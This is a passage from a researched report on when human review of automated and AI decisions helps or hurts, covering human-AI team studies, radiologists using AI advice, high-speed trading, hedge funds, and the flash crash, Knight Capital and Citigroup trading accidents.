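A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so every time a person overrides the AI, they either fix an error or create one. The AI alone made 27 errors per 100 reviews, and the team made 31. If people fixed 11 of the AI's errors, for example, they also changed 15 of its correct answers to wrong ones. With the birds, the team made 10 errors per 100, so people fixed at least 17 more errors than they created.

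Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can tell fake reviews from real ones with only 55% accuracy, which is close to chance, would have little idea which of the AI's answers to reject. This is a hypothesis, since nobody measured that judgment separately, but it would explain why the same AI helped in one task and was wasted in the other. If it is right, heavy oversight works poorly when the machine outperforms its reviewers, and those are the machines an organisation would most like to run with little oversight.

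### How radiologists misuse good advice

Skilled professionals can also fail to benefit from an AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied whether 227 radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. All of the radiologists saw the chest X-ray. The AI had learned only from X-rays and gave a probability for each condition. Because many of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

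The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their own estimates moved about 18% of the way towards the AI's, but on average they were no more accurate and took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history did make them more accurate, which shows that they had useful information the AI lacked.

Doctors improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when it was unsure, and these effects cancelled out on average. The losses are odd, because someone who reasons perfectly should never do worse on average with extra information.

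Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The doctors gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent, although it came from the same X-ray they were reading. If a doctor has already taken a faint shadow into account and the AI reports a raised probability because of that shadow, the doctor counts the shadow twice.

The researchers estimated the size of these mistakes using odds (a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25). Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, multiplies your odds by the strength of the new evidence. The doctors behaved as if they raised their own odds to the power 0.88 and the strength of the AI's evidence to the power 0.26 before multiplying them. A perfect reasoner would use a power of 1 for both.

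Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the AI's prediction alone would multiply the odds by 4. If the prediction is based on new evidence, the chance should rise to 50%. If it is based only on the shadow the doctor already saw, the chance should stay at 20%. With the estimated weights, the doctor's odds become 0.25^0.88 × 4^0.26, or about 0.42, which is a 30% chance. That is too low if the evidence is new and too high if it isn't.

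So these doctors mostly had the opposite of automation bias, yet the AI's uncertain predictions still misled them. Telling reviewers to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, wouldn't fix both mistakes, but changing the AI might. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI could make a better partner if it learned from information the person doesn't have.

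The researchers also calculated from the experimental data who should handle each case. It was usually the AI alone or the doctor alone, and rarely a doctor who had seen the AI's prediction. The AI would decide the cases where it was confident, and doctors would read the uncertain ones without its help. For one of the conditions, a doctor would see about half the cases if missing the condition is serious enough. This would produce better decisions than sending every case to an unaided doctor, and would save about $4.90 a patient in doctors' time. The researchers did not try this in a hospital.

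In a small image classification experiment described by Vaccaro and colleagues, Hemmer and colleagues tried something similar. They trained an AI to estimate how well a person would do on each image, and to hand over the images where the person was likely to do better than the AI. The team scored 84%, against 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. This is lighter oversight than approval, since no person looked at the images that the AI kept. However, only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis divided the work in advance, and in one of them the team did worse than people alone.

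### A theorem about combining two opinions

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that even perfectly rational reviewers would face a difficulty. The theorem covers two or more predictors, such as a person and an AI, who answer yes-or-no questions by giving probabilities. Each predictor is calibrated, so when it gives a probability of 70%, the answer is yes 70% of the time. The team has a fixed rule for turning the probabilities into one answer, such as averaging them or following the most confident predictor.

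According to the theorem, any such rule will sometimes be less accurate than even the worst predictor, unless it practically always follows the same predictor. The following small example uses the method of the proof. Two hospital wards have 32 patients each, of whom three are ill. In the first ward, the doctor correctly identifies 27 patients as healthy but can't tell the three ill patients from the other two, so the doctor gives all five a 60% chance of illness. The AI correctly identifies those two as healthy but can't tell the three ill patients from the other 27, so it gives all 30 a 10% chance. In the second ward, the doctor and the AI swap roles.

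The doctor and the AI each make five mistakes alone, two in one ward and three in the other. Suppose the team follows whichever of them is more confident. For every ill patient, one estimates a 60% chance of illness and the other estimates 10%. The 10% is further from 50%, so the team follows it and misses all six ill patients. Averaging the two estimates gives 35%, so the team again misses all six. With either method, the team does worse than the doctor or the AI alone.

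The theorem shows that mixed teams can lose even when each member has good judgment, but not that they usually do. In the example, a team that kept records would discover that a 60% prediction paired with a 10% prediction always meant illness, and could then diagnose everyone correctly. Peng and colleagues point out that successful methods for combining predictions either learn from records in this way or rely on predictors whose errors are independent. The errors of a person and an AI looking at the same X-ray may not be independent. The theorem doesn't cover cases where some mistakes are worse than others, or where there are more than two possible answers.

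The one safe exception is to let one party make all the decisions and have the other override it only when completely certain. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the 5% of cases in which the second party is wrong may be the ones in which the two disagree. Even people who feel completely certain can be wrong. This arrangement is close to a veto that people save for obvious errors, and it fits the chess experiments in which a weak partner could help a strong one only by intervening rarely.

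To learn when to trust an AI, people have to find out how their decisions turned out, but many experiments don't provide this feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier studies and found tentative evidence of better results when people received it. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with gains when people also got feedback and with losses when they didn't. Laboratory experiments may therefore underestimate reviewers who do the same job for years, at least in jobs where mistakes come to light.

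### Who trusts the machine too much

The radiologists relied on the AI too little, but other people rely on it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested how reliance on AI varies with knowledge of it. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI, and the researchers varied how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested.

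People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they know. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected how much people relied on the advice.

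If soldiers behave the same way, a short introduction to AI could make a reviewer worse at catching its errors. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little because fairly junior personnel would do such a task, but a trained radar operator has practised it, works under pressure and may have to live with the consequences of a mistake.

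### Newer AI

The meta-analysis covers studies up to mid-2023, when chatbots such as ChatGPT were new. Mixed teams' average performance relative to the better of person or AI alone rose from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to +0.11 in those from the first half of 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

That improvement has not carried over to generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Human-AI teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Excluding the outlying experiments reduces the loss to 0.20.

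The second result comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the rest didn't measure how the AI performed alone. The analysis also covers many kinds of joint work, and it's less clear than in the earlier analysis how often a person made the final decision. It includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so most of the systems tested are probably weaker than today's. Teams that divided the work did better than those that didn't, although the researchers warn that other differences between the experiments could explain this.

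A study of brain scans suggests that it may matter who has the final word. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) tested 11 radiologists and an AI, both alone and with each other's support. The scores are balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to scans with and without the finding:

| Who decided | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI with a radiologist's support | 0.841 |
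| AI alone | 0.824 |
| Radiologist with the AI's support | 0.743 |
| Radiologist alone | 0.698 |

The radiologists improved with the AI's help but remained well behind the AI alone. When the AI made the decision, their input helped it a little, but the gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the AI's own score, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.774 to 0.874. The gap between the second and third rows matters more, because a hospital would lose that much by letting these radiologists overrule this AI.

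In real hospitals, reviewers' behavior also changes over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. From the rejection rate alone, we can't tell whether they learned that the AI was usually right or stopped checking so carefully.

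Follow-up scans give some idea of how often the overrides were correct. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of follow-up scans done within 30 days. Some of those overrides were probably mistakes, but treatment can also dissolve a clot, and doctors don't choose at random which patients to scan again.

Reviewers can also have a good reason to check less as a machine improves. Gérard Cachon, a professor of operations quoted by Wharton Human AI Research, argues that motivating careful inspection becomes more expensive when the inspector seldom finds anything. Suppose a proper check takes effort that a reviewer values at £1, and the employer only knows the reviewer has checked when they catch an error. To make checking worthwhile, the reward for each catch has to be at least £20 if the AI is wrong 5%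 of the time, and at least £200 if it is wrong 0.5% of the time.

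## Share trading: floor traders, hedge funds and high-speed algorithms

Some share trades happen too fast for a person to approve them. On a modern stock exchange, a computer keeps a list of offers to buy and sell each share. Trading firms called market makers post both kinds of offer. One might offer to buy a share at 99p and sell it at 101p. Market makers earn their money from this 2p gap, called the spread, which other investors pay to be able to trade immediately.

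A posted offer can go out of date. Suppose news raises the value of the share to 105p. Until the market maker cancels its offer to sell at 101p, anyone can buy at that price and gain about 4p a share. Traders call this "sniping" a stale quote. The news is often a price change in a related market, such as index futures in Chicago, and every fast firm receives it at almost the same moment. Because the exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, the first firm gets the whole gain. The market maker is also racing to cancel its offer. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm has to pay for speed because the others do.

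### Races that last millionths of a second

Ordinary market data identify only the winners of these races, so for years nobody knew how common the races were. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange from 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The researchers counted a race when at least two traders went for the same share at the same price almost simultaneously, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

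The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The first successful message beat the first unsuccessful one by an average of 79 microseconds (millionths of a second), though the most common margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. A share's races took up 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of its trading volume. In about 4% of races, small random delays inside the exchange's computers gave the win to a message that had arrived slightly later.

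A person takes about a fifth of a second just to react to something on a screen. About 2,500 races of average length could run one after another in that time, so having a person veto individual trades is as impractical as having them approve each one.

The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money when the shares were valued one second later. But six firms won 82% of the races, and they took much of their winnings from slower traders, who had posted 58% by volume of the offers that the racers took. Market makers widen their spreads to cover these losses, so other investors pay for the races indirectly. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at about 0.005% of the value traded, or 50p on a £10,000 order. They estimate that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of trading, as measured by the spread, by 17%. Extrapolated from this one exchange to the world's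 share markets, their figures suggest that about $5 billion a year is at stake.

High-speed trading is about as clear a win for light oversight as there is. In the break-even rule, D, the cost of delay, is the entire gain from the trade, so even a perfect, unpaid reviewer would leave the firm worse off. But light oversight only helps a firm beat other traders. Much of a fast firm's gain is a slower firm's loss, and all the fast firms pay for cables, microwave links and computers next door to the exchange. Horowitz's worry about two armies that both speed up applies fairly well here.

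The advantage of speed also depends on the exchange's rules. Aquilina and colleagues discuss frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval and then matches them all together. If the interval were a tenth of a second, a lead of 10 microseconds would almost never matter, but people would still be too slow to approve orders. A human reviewer could keep up only if the exchange made everyone wait for minutes, which most investors would not want.

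### Limits at machine speed

People can still oversee a trading algorithm by setting limits in advance on which shares it can trade, how large an order it can send, how far from the current price it can bid and how much it can own at once. Software then checks each order against these limits. Aquilina and colleagues describe a similar step at the exchange itself, where computers run risk checks on traders' messages before passing them on to be matched.

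A check like this is fast because it only compares two numbers and doesn't judge whether the trade is a good idea. Approval reduces losses by catching bad actions, whereas a limit mostly reduces L, the loss from a bad action that nobody catches. Suppose an algorithm may hold at most £1 million of a share. If the price falls 5% after it buys, the firm loses at most £50,000, however foolish the reason for buying was. With a limit of £10 million, the same mistake could cost £500,000.

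Limits also have an f, the chance of blocking a good action. A £1 million cap will sometimes stop a profitable trade, and a trader who keeps hitting the cap will ask for a higher one. A limit on each order can miss a fault that produces thousands of small orders, each within the limit, so firms also need limits on the total. People also have to write the limits into software and switch them on correctly, and they have sometimes failed to do so, at great expense.

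People still do the slower jobs. They test an algorithm before using it, watch its profits and losses during the day, and turn it off if something looks wrong. Turning it off is a veto over the whole program rather than a single trade, and it can only prevent damage that would happen after somebody notices the problem.

### When the New York trading floor closed

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) still has traders on its floor, although computers handle most of its trading. In March 2020 it sent the floor traders home because of COVID-19, which gave researchers a rare chance to see what happens when people leave an automated market.

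Two groups worked on the floor. Floor brokers carried out orders for clients such as investment funds. Designated market makers each had a duty to keep trading orderly in a set of shares, especially at the opening and closing auctions, which set the day's first and last prices. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020) reports that about 80% of trading volume was already electronic. During the closure, the market makers carried on remotely, but the floor brokers could not execute trades.

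The exchange's own researchers compared the market before and after 23 March, the day the floor closed, and found that spreads widened. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the closure. Share prices had been collapsing before it and were recovering after it, so spreads would have changed anyway.

To separate the effect of the closure from that of the pandemic, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared the change in NYSE shares with the change in similar shares on Nasdaq, a rival exchange that had no floor to close. Suppose the average spread rose from 10 cents to 16 on the NYSE, and from 10 to 14 on Nasdaq. The pandemic would explain the 4-cent rise on both exchanges, and the closure would explain the other 2 cents on the NYSE. This works only if the two groups of shares would have moved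 in parallel had the floor stayed open, which is plausible for well-matched shares but not certain in a month like that one.

The researchers found that the market got worse without its floor traders. Rearick reports in *Human Stock Traders Still Have an Edge Over Robots at the NYSE* that spreads, measured as a proportion of the share price, rose by 11% relative to the comparison shares. The University at Buffalo (2023), Roesch's employer, reported that pricing errors, meaning gaps between a share's price and what public information suggests it is worth, rose by 2% to 6%. An 11% rise would turn a 10-cent spread into one of about 11 cents, which is trivial for someone buying a few shares but noticeable for a pension fund trading millions.

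The floor reopened in stages, which gave the researchers a way to look for the reason. On 26 May, floor brokers returned in reduced numbers, while the market makers they normally dealt with stayed remote and the auctions remained automatic (NYSE, 2020). On 17 June, some market makers came back and could run auctions by hand, though they could not accept spoken bids or offers, according to Mondo Visione's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens To Designated Market Makers* (2020).

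Brogaard and colleagues conclude from these two stages that meeting in person passes on valuable information that algorithms lack. For example, a broker might gather from a conversation that a large seller is waiting, before any order has reached a computer. A second reason, Roesch told the University at Buffalo, is that clients can allow a broker some freedom in how to carry out an order.

The exchange gave its own examples on the day the brokers returned. Trading in Hertz and LATAM Airlines had opened late after regulatory halts, and floor brokers accounted for more than 27% of the volume in each opening auction. This fits the idea that people are most useful in unusual situations, but it shows only that investors used the brokers. The exchange also had an interest in promoting its floor.

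Hu and Murphy (2020) studied the same closure in *Vestigial Tails?* but found that the closing auction worked better without the floor. The prices that the exchange publishes shortly before the auction to indicate its result became more accurate. An early version of the Brogaard study, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, had found that floor traders helped most around the opening and closing auctions. The two teams therefore disagree about the part of the day when floor traders do most of their work.

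They did measure different things, and the closure removed a trading privilege as well as people. Floor brokers had near-exclusive access to the closing auction during the last ten minutes of trading. In a later version of their paper, Hu and Murphy argue that large late orders move the closing price and that this move then tends to reverse. If an exchange gave the same access to a computer program, it would probably have the same problem, so their result may be more about the access than about the brokers.

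In either case, the closure tested the effect of having people in a market, but nobody on the floor was checking trading algorithms' orders before they took effect. The study by Brogaard and colleagues is good evidence that people can have knowledge that a largely automated system lacks, and a reviewer needs such knowledge to be useful. It doesn't show whether a bank should make a trader approve its algorithm's orders.

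### Hedge funds run by rules and by judgment

Hedge funds, which invest money for institutions and wealthy people, often hold an investment for days or months. At that pace, a person has time to approve every trade, so the results depend much more on the quality of the decisions than on their speed.

In *Man vs. Machine*, Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017) compared systematic and discretionary funds between 1996 and 2014. Systematic funds have light oversight because a computer follows rules with little or no daily human intervention, while in discretionary funds people make the daily decisions. The researchers sorted more than 9,000 funds by searching the funds' own descriptions for words such as "algorithm" and "model". They studied macro funds, which bet on things like interest rates and currencies, separately from equity funds, which mostly trade shares.

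All four authors had worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds through its Man AHL division. They argue that investors are too wary of such funds. Their figures are still worth considering, but the choices behind them need a close look for this reason.

The main choice is how to adjust for risk. A fund that simply holds shares does well when the stock market rises, and its manager deserves little credit for that. The researchers therefore estimated how closely each group of funds followed several well-known sources of return, such as shares, bonds and the tendency of recent winners to keep rising. They subtracted what those sources would have earned and called the remainder alpha. The last column below shows alpha divided by the volatility of the adjusted returns, how much they typically vary over a year.

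| Type of fund | Return a year | Alpha a year | Volatility | Alpha per unit of volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.01% | 4.85% | 10.9% | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.86% | 1.57% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 2.88% | 1.11% | 3.2% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.09% | 1.22% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

The returns are after fees and in excess of short-term interest rates. Among equity funds, alpha was nearly the same with people making the daily decisions (1.2%) as without (1.1%). Among macro funds, the systematic ones appear to have done much better, at 4.9% compared with 1.6%.

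But the systematic macro funds also took about twice as much risk as the discretionary ones. Investors who borrowed to double their stake in the discretionary funds would have raised volatility to 10.9% and alpha to about 3.4%, ignoring the cost of doing so. The gap of 3.28 percentage points could also be due to luck, since it is 1.66 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

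One adjustment accounts for 1.9 points of the 3.3-point gap. Systematic macro funds behaved partly as if they owned options that pay out when American share prices move a long way in either direction. Such options work like insurance and lose money in most years. Harvey and colleagues estimate that this cost the systematic funds 3.21% a year and the discretionary ones 1.28%, and the adjustment adds both amounts back. This is reasonable, since investors do value insurance, but someone who only cared about the money they ended up with would look at the first column, where the gap is 2.15 points.

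The researchers also chose not to adjust for trend-following, a simple strategy of buying what has been rising and selling what has been falling, because it was not well documented in 1996. Many systematic macro funds follow trends, so some of their alpha may come from using this one good rule early. An investor today could buy the same strategy cheaply.

Returns differed more between individual managers than between the two approaches, so an investor would have gained more from choosing a good manager than from choosing the better approach. Depending on the type of fund, a manager at the 75th percentile earned 5.5 to 7.7 percentage points a year more than one at the 25th.

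The funds in this comparison differed in their strategies, staff and markets, as well as in how much of the trading people decided. Many discretionary managers use computer models but many don't, so not all of their funds are examples of heavy oversight of a machine. The study is fair evidence that a trading program can run for years with few human decisions and do no worse than professionals. It doesn't show how the same program would have performed if somebody had reviewed its trades.

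### The tariff shock of April 2025

An average over 19 years can hide what happens when conditions suddenly change. On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced sweeping tariffs on imports. Markets plunged, then recovered most of their losses by the end of the month as policy shifted. The discretionary macro funds tracked by the research firm HFR gained 1.4% that month, while the systematic ones lost about 4.0% (*Equity Hedge Gains, Macro Falls Through Historic April Volatility Surge*, 2025).

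Hedgeweek (2025) reported that by the end of May, systematic funds were down more than 11% for the year, while discretionary macro funds were up nearly 7%. The two figures come from different firms that track different sets of funds, so the 18-point gap is approximate. Man AHL's Alpha Programme had lost 10.6%.

In such a market, a program can follow a trend-following rule perfectly and lose money again and again. For example, a program might buy after a price rises by 5% and sell after it falls by 5%. If the price goes from 100 to 105, the program buys. If the price then drops to 99.75, the program sells and loses 5.25. When the price climbs back to about 104.74, the program buys again, and it loses again when the price next falls. A person who understood that the price was moving because one politician kept changing course might have stopped trading until the market settled.

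But the same rule does well when a shock sends prices a long way in one direction. That is why systematic macro funds resembled insurance in the study by Harvey and colleagues, whereas the returns of discretionary macro funds dipped at the end of 2008, during the financial crisis. The kind of shock matters because rules that follow trends tend to suffer when prices keep reversing, while people with large bets on rising markets suffer when markets crash.

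Discretionary funds stayed ahead for the rest of 2025. HFR's index of them gained 17.28% over the year, the best result of any macro group, according to The Full FX's *Macro Funds End 2025 Strongly as Hedge Funds Thrive* (2026). The order reversed in 2026. Institutional Investor's *Systematic Hedge Funds Deliver Near-Record Returns in September* reports that managed futures funds, most of which follow rules, gained 14.34% from January to September, while global macro funds, which include both discretionary and rule-following funds, gained 8%.

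This was not because 2026 was calm. Hedgeweek's *Macro hedge funds outperform in August amid volatile policy environment* reported that discretionary macro funds gained 2.5% and quantitative ones 2% that month, while the US Treasury was intervening to hold down borrowing costs. People can misjudge political events too. In November, Institutional Investor's *Macro’s Old Guard Is Running in Place* reported that Greg Coffey's fund, Kirkoswald, had the worst month in its history after Brazil's election results reportedly surprised it. Caxton Macro, which the veteran trader Andrew Law manages personally, was down 13.9% for the year. April 2025 shows how rules can fail, but anyone who switched from systematic to discretionary funds because of it would probably have regretted switching by September 2026.

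### What a sudden change does to the case for autonomy

The break-even rule helps explain why a shock can justify more oversight. In the earlier example where an error loses only 10, review wasn't worthwhile with a machine that was wrong 5% of the time. If a shock raises that to 20%, review saves 0.2 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.20 and forfeits 0.8 × 0.04 × 10 = 0.32. Review is then worth 0.88 per action, before subtracting delay and wages.

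However, that assumes the reviewer is as good as before, and the conditions are new to the reviewer too. If the reviewer now catches only 20% of errors instead of 60%, review saves 0.40 and loses 0.32, and even a small delay would cancel the remaining gain of 0.08. If the reviewer also starts blocking more good trades, the firm is better off letting the machine trade without review or switching it off.

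Switching off a trading program, or cutting the size of its trades, has an advantage over reviewing them one by one, because the person only needs to know that the program is now working in conditions it wasn't built for, not which trades are wrong. A fund could set a rule for this in advance, such as halving all positions when prices become twice as volatile as usual. But that rule would also cut positions at the start of a long crash, when a trend-following program would make the most money.

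### Evidence on combining people with a model

Two well-known studies of AI "analysts" come near the question of whether people should override a trading model, without testing it.

In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2024), Sean Cao, Wei Jiang and colleagues trained an AI to predict share returns from company reports and economic data, and compared its forecasts with those of professional analysts. The AI beat most of the analysts. The analysts did better when knowing a company well helped, as with firms in financial distress or firms whose value lay in intangible assets such as patents and brands. Combining the two improved on the AI alone and greatly reduced the number of extreme errors.

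However, the researchers fed the analysts' forecasts into the model, which calculated how much weight to give them. The analysts did not see the AI's predictions and decide whether to overrule them. This avoids the radiologists' weighting mistakes. It suggests that a firm might get more from its experts by using their opinions as data than by letting them make the final decision.

The other study comes from Stanford, where Ed deHaan, Suzie Noh and colleagues built an AI analyst that used only public information. In *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information* (2025), the AI adjusted the holdings of American mutual funds in a simulation of every quarter from 1990 to 2020, and it beat 93% of the managers. No manager in 1990 could have run such a modern model. If many investors had used it, they would have bid up the shares it picked, and much of the advantage would have vanished. The study also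 compares each manager's portfolio with the AI's revision of it, and the managers had no chance to reject the changes.

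## Three trading accidents: the 2010 flash crash, Knight Capital and Citigroup

Average returns show little about how people cope when a trading program goes wrong. Regulators' reports on the worst failures often record what each person and program did, to the minute or even the second. But regulators don't write reports about the days when a check worked, so accidents can show how oversight fails but not how often it does.

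### The flash crash, 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the main official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about European debt, a large fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The manager set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. Oversight was light, and the manager's advance limit was on share of volume when it should have been on price or time.

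Volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. Fast trading firms bought some of the contracts, then began selling them to one another. In about 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. A program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 changed hands. If firms passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 50,000, the program would sell 4,500, even though there were no more real buyers than before.

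The same fund manager had made another very large sale within the previous year, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. The two sales are close to a comparison of heavier and lighter oversight of the same job. But the market was under more stress on 6 May, and the programs had different instructions, so human involvement wasn't the only difference.

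At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had programmed it to do this whenever a chain of automatic sell orders threatened to push the price too far, so nobody had to approve the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with starting the recovery, because traders could enter, change or cancel orders during it.

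A short stop in trading might help by giving other buyers time to make offers. Suppose sellers want to sell 1,000 contracts at once, and the only offers to buy are for 200 contracts at $100 and 800 at $90. If the exchange matches the orders immediately, 800 contracts sell for $90, and the low price sets off more automatic selling. If it waits five seconds, other buyers may offer $99 for those 800, and the price hardly falls.

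Somebody already watching a screen can place or cancel an order in five seconds, but can't find out why prices are falling. The pause probably helped more by letting offers to buy build up and programs recalculate than by giving people time to think. CME Group had an interest in praising its own system, and prices might have turned at that moment anyway, but the timing is striking.

Pauses did some harm in the market for individual shares. Many trading firms' programs stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that people could assess the situation. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers. Some firms went back to trading by hand but, like the overloaded reviewer in the queueing example, couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume, so they had to concentrate on a few shares.

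With so few real offers left, some sell orders reached "stub quotes", which were offers at absurd prices such as a penny that market makers posted as placeholders and never expected anyone to accept. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The futures exchange had stopped everyone at once and kept collecting orders, whereas the pauses at individual firms removed buyers while other people's programs continued to sell.

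The pause worked even though nobody knew what had caused the crash, and people still argue about the cause. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its accident began with a software update, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A Knight program called SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 the firm stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once an order was complete, and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

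On 27 July 2012, Knight's technicians began installing new code on eight servers. The new code used the same on-switch as Power Peg, code they meant to delete. One technician did not copy the new code to the eighth server. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. People therefore had 89 minutes to use a veto, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alarms and staff didn't generally read them.

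When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares.

Knight's senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The firm had given that account a $2 million limit but hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The limit worked only if someone remembered it, saw that the account had passed it and stopped the trading.

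The technology team left SMARS trading while they looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to start Power Peg too. After about 45 minutes, Knight had accumulated $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

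Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If they grew steadily, an automatic $2 million limit would have stopped the trading within a second. A $100 million limit would have stopped it after about 40 seconds, and Knight would have lost about $7 million if losses were proportional to the size of the positions.

Knight's trades averaged 1,500 a second, too fast for anyone to approve, but a person could easily have checked the eight servers. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the accident. Suppose the check took a second technician an hour and cost $100. With $460 million at stake, it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such an accident by more than one in 4.6 million. Requiring human approval for changes to a trading program can therefore make sense even when people can't approve each trade.

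Knight had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't broadly review whether its other systems could send bad orders too.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup had many more checks than Knight, some by people and some by software. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority both investigated its accident. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the fullest timeline.

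At 8:48 a.m. on a British bank holiday, the team that watched the bank's own automated orders handed over to another desk because of planned leave. At 8:54, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of share index units instead of the box for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

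The trader did check the size of the order, but looked at a field that relied on a failed price feed. The software had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader saw the expected number and carried on. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

At 8:56, a window appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The bank had two kinds of limit: "hard blocks", which cancelled an order whatever the trader wanted, and "soft blocks", which a trader could dismiss. The trader could have cancelled everything, but clicked "Override soft warnings". The trader then clicked "OK" in another window, which gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended.

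The trader had made the mistake, the machine had flagged it, and the same trader then had to decide whether the warning was correct. This was formally an approval, but it differed from a reviewer checking a machine's proposal. A second person might have been more suspicious.

The warnings had also become routine. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader involved in an earlier incident, in November 2020, had said the pop-up appeared frequently. The bank's auditors had found that year that managers weren't monitoring how often traders overrode soft blocks. If 999 out of 1,000 pop-ups are harmless, a trader who clicks through them all is nearly always right and gets very little practice at spotting the exception.

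The orders went to an algorithm that would spread the selling over the day, which slowed the damage. Within six seconds, the monitoring system showed the covering desk 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but the desk didn't escalate them. As European markets fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why, without realising that their own bank was selling. Another monitoring team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email at 9:31.

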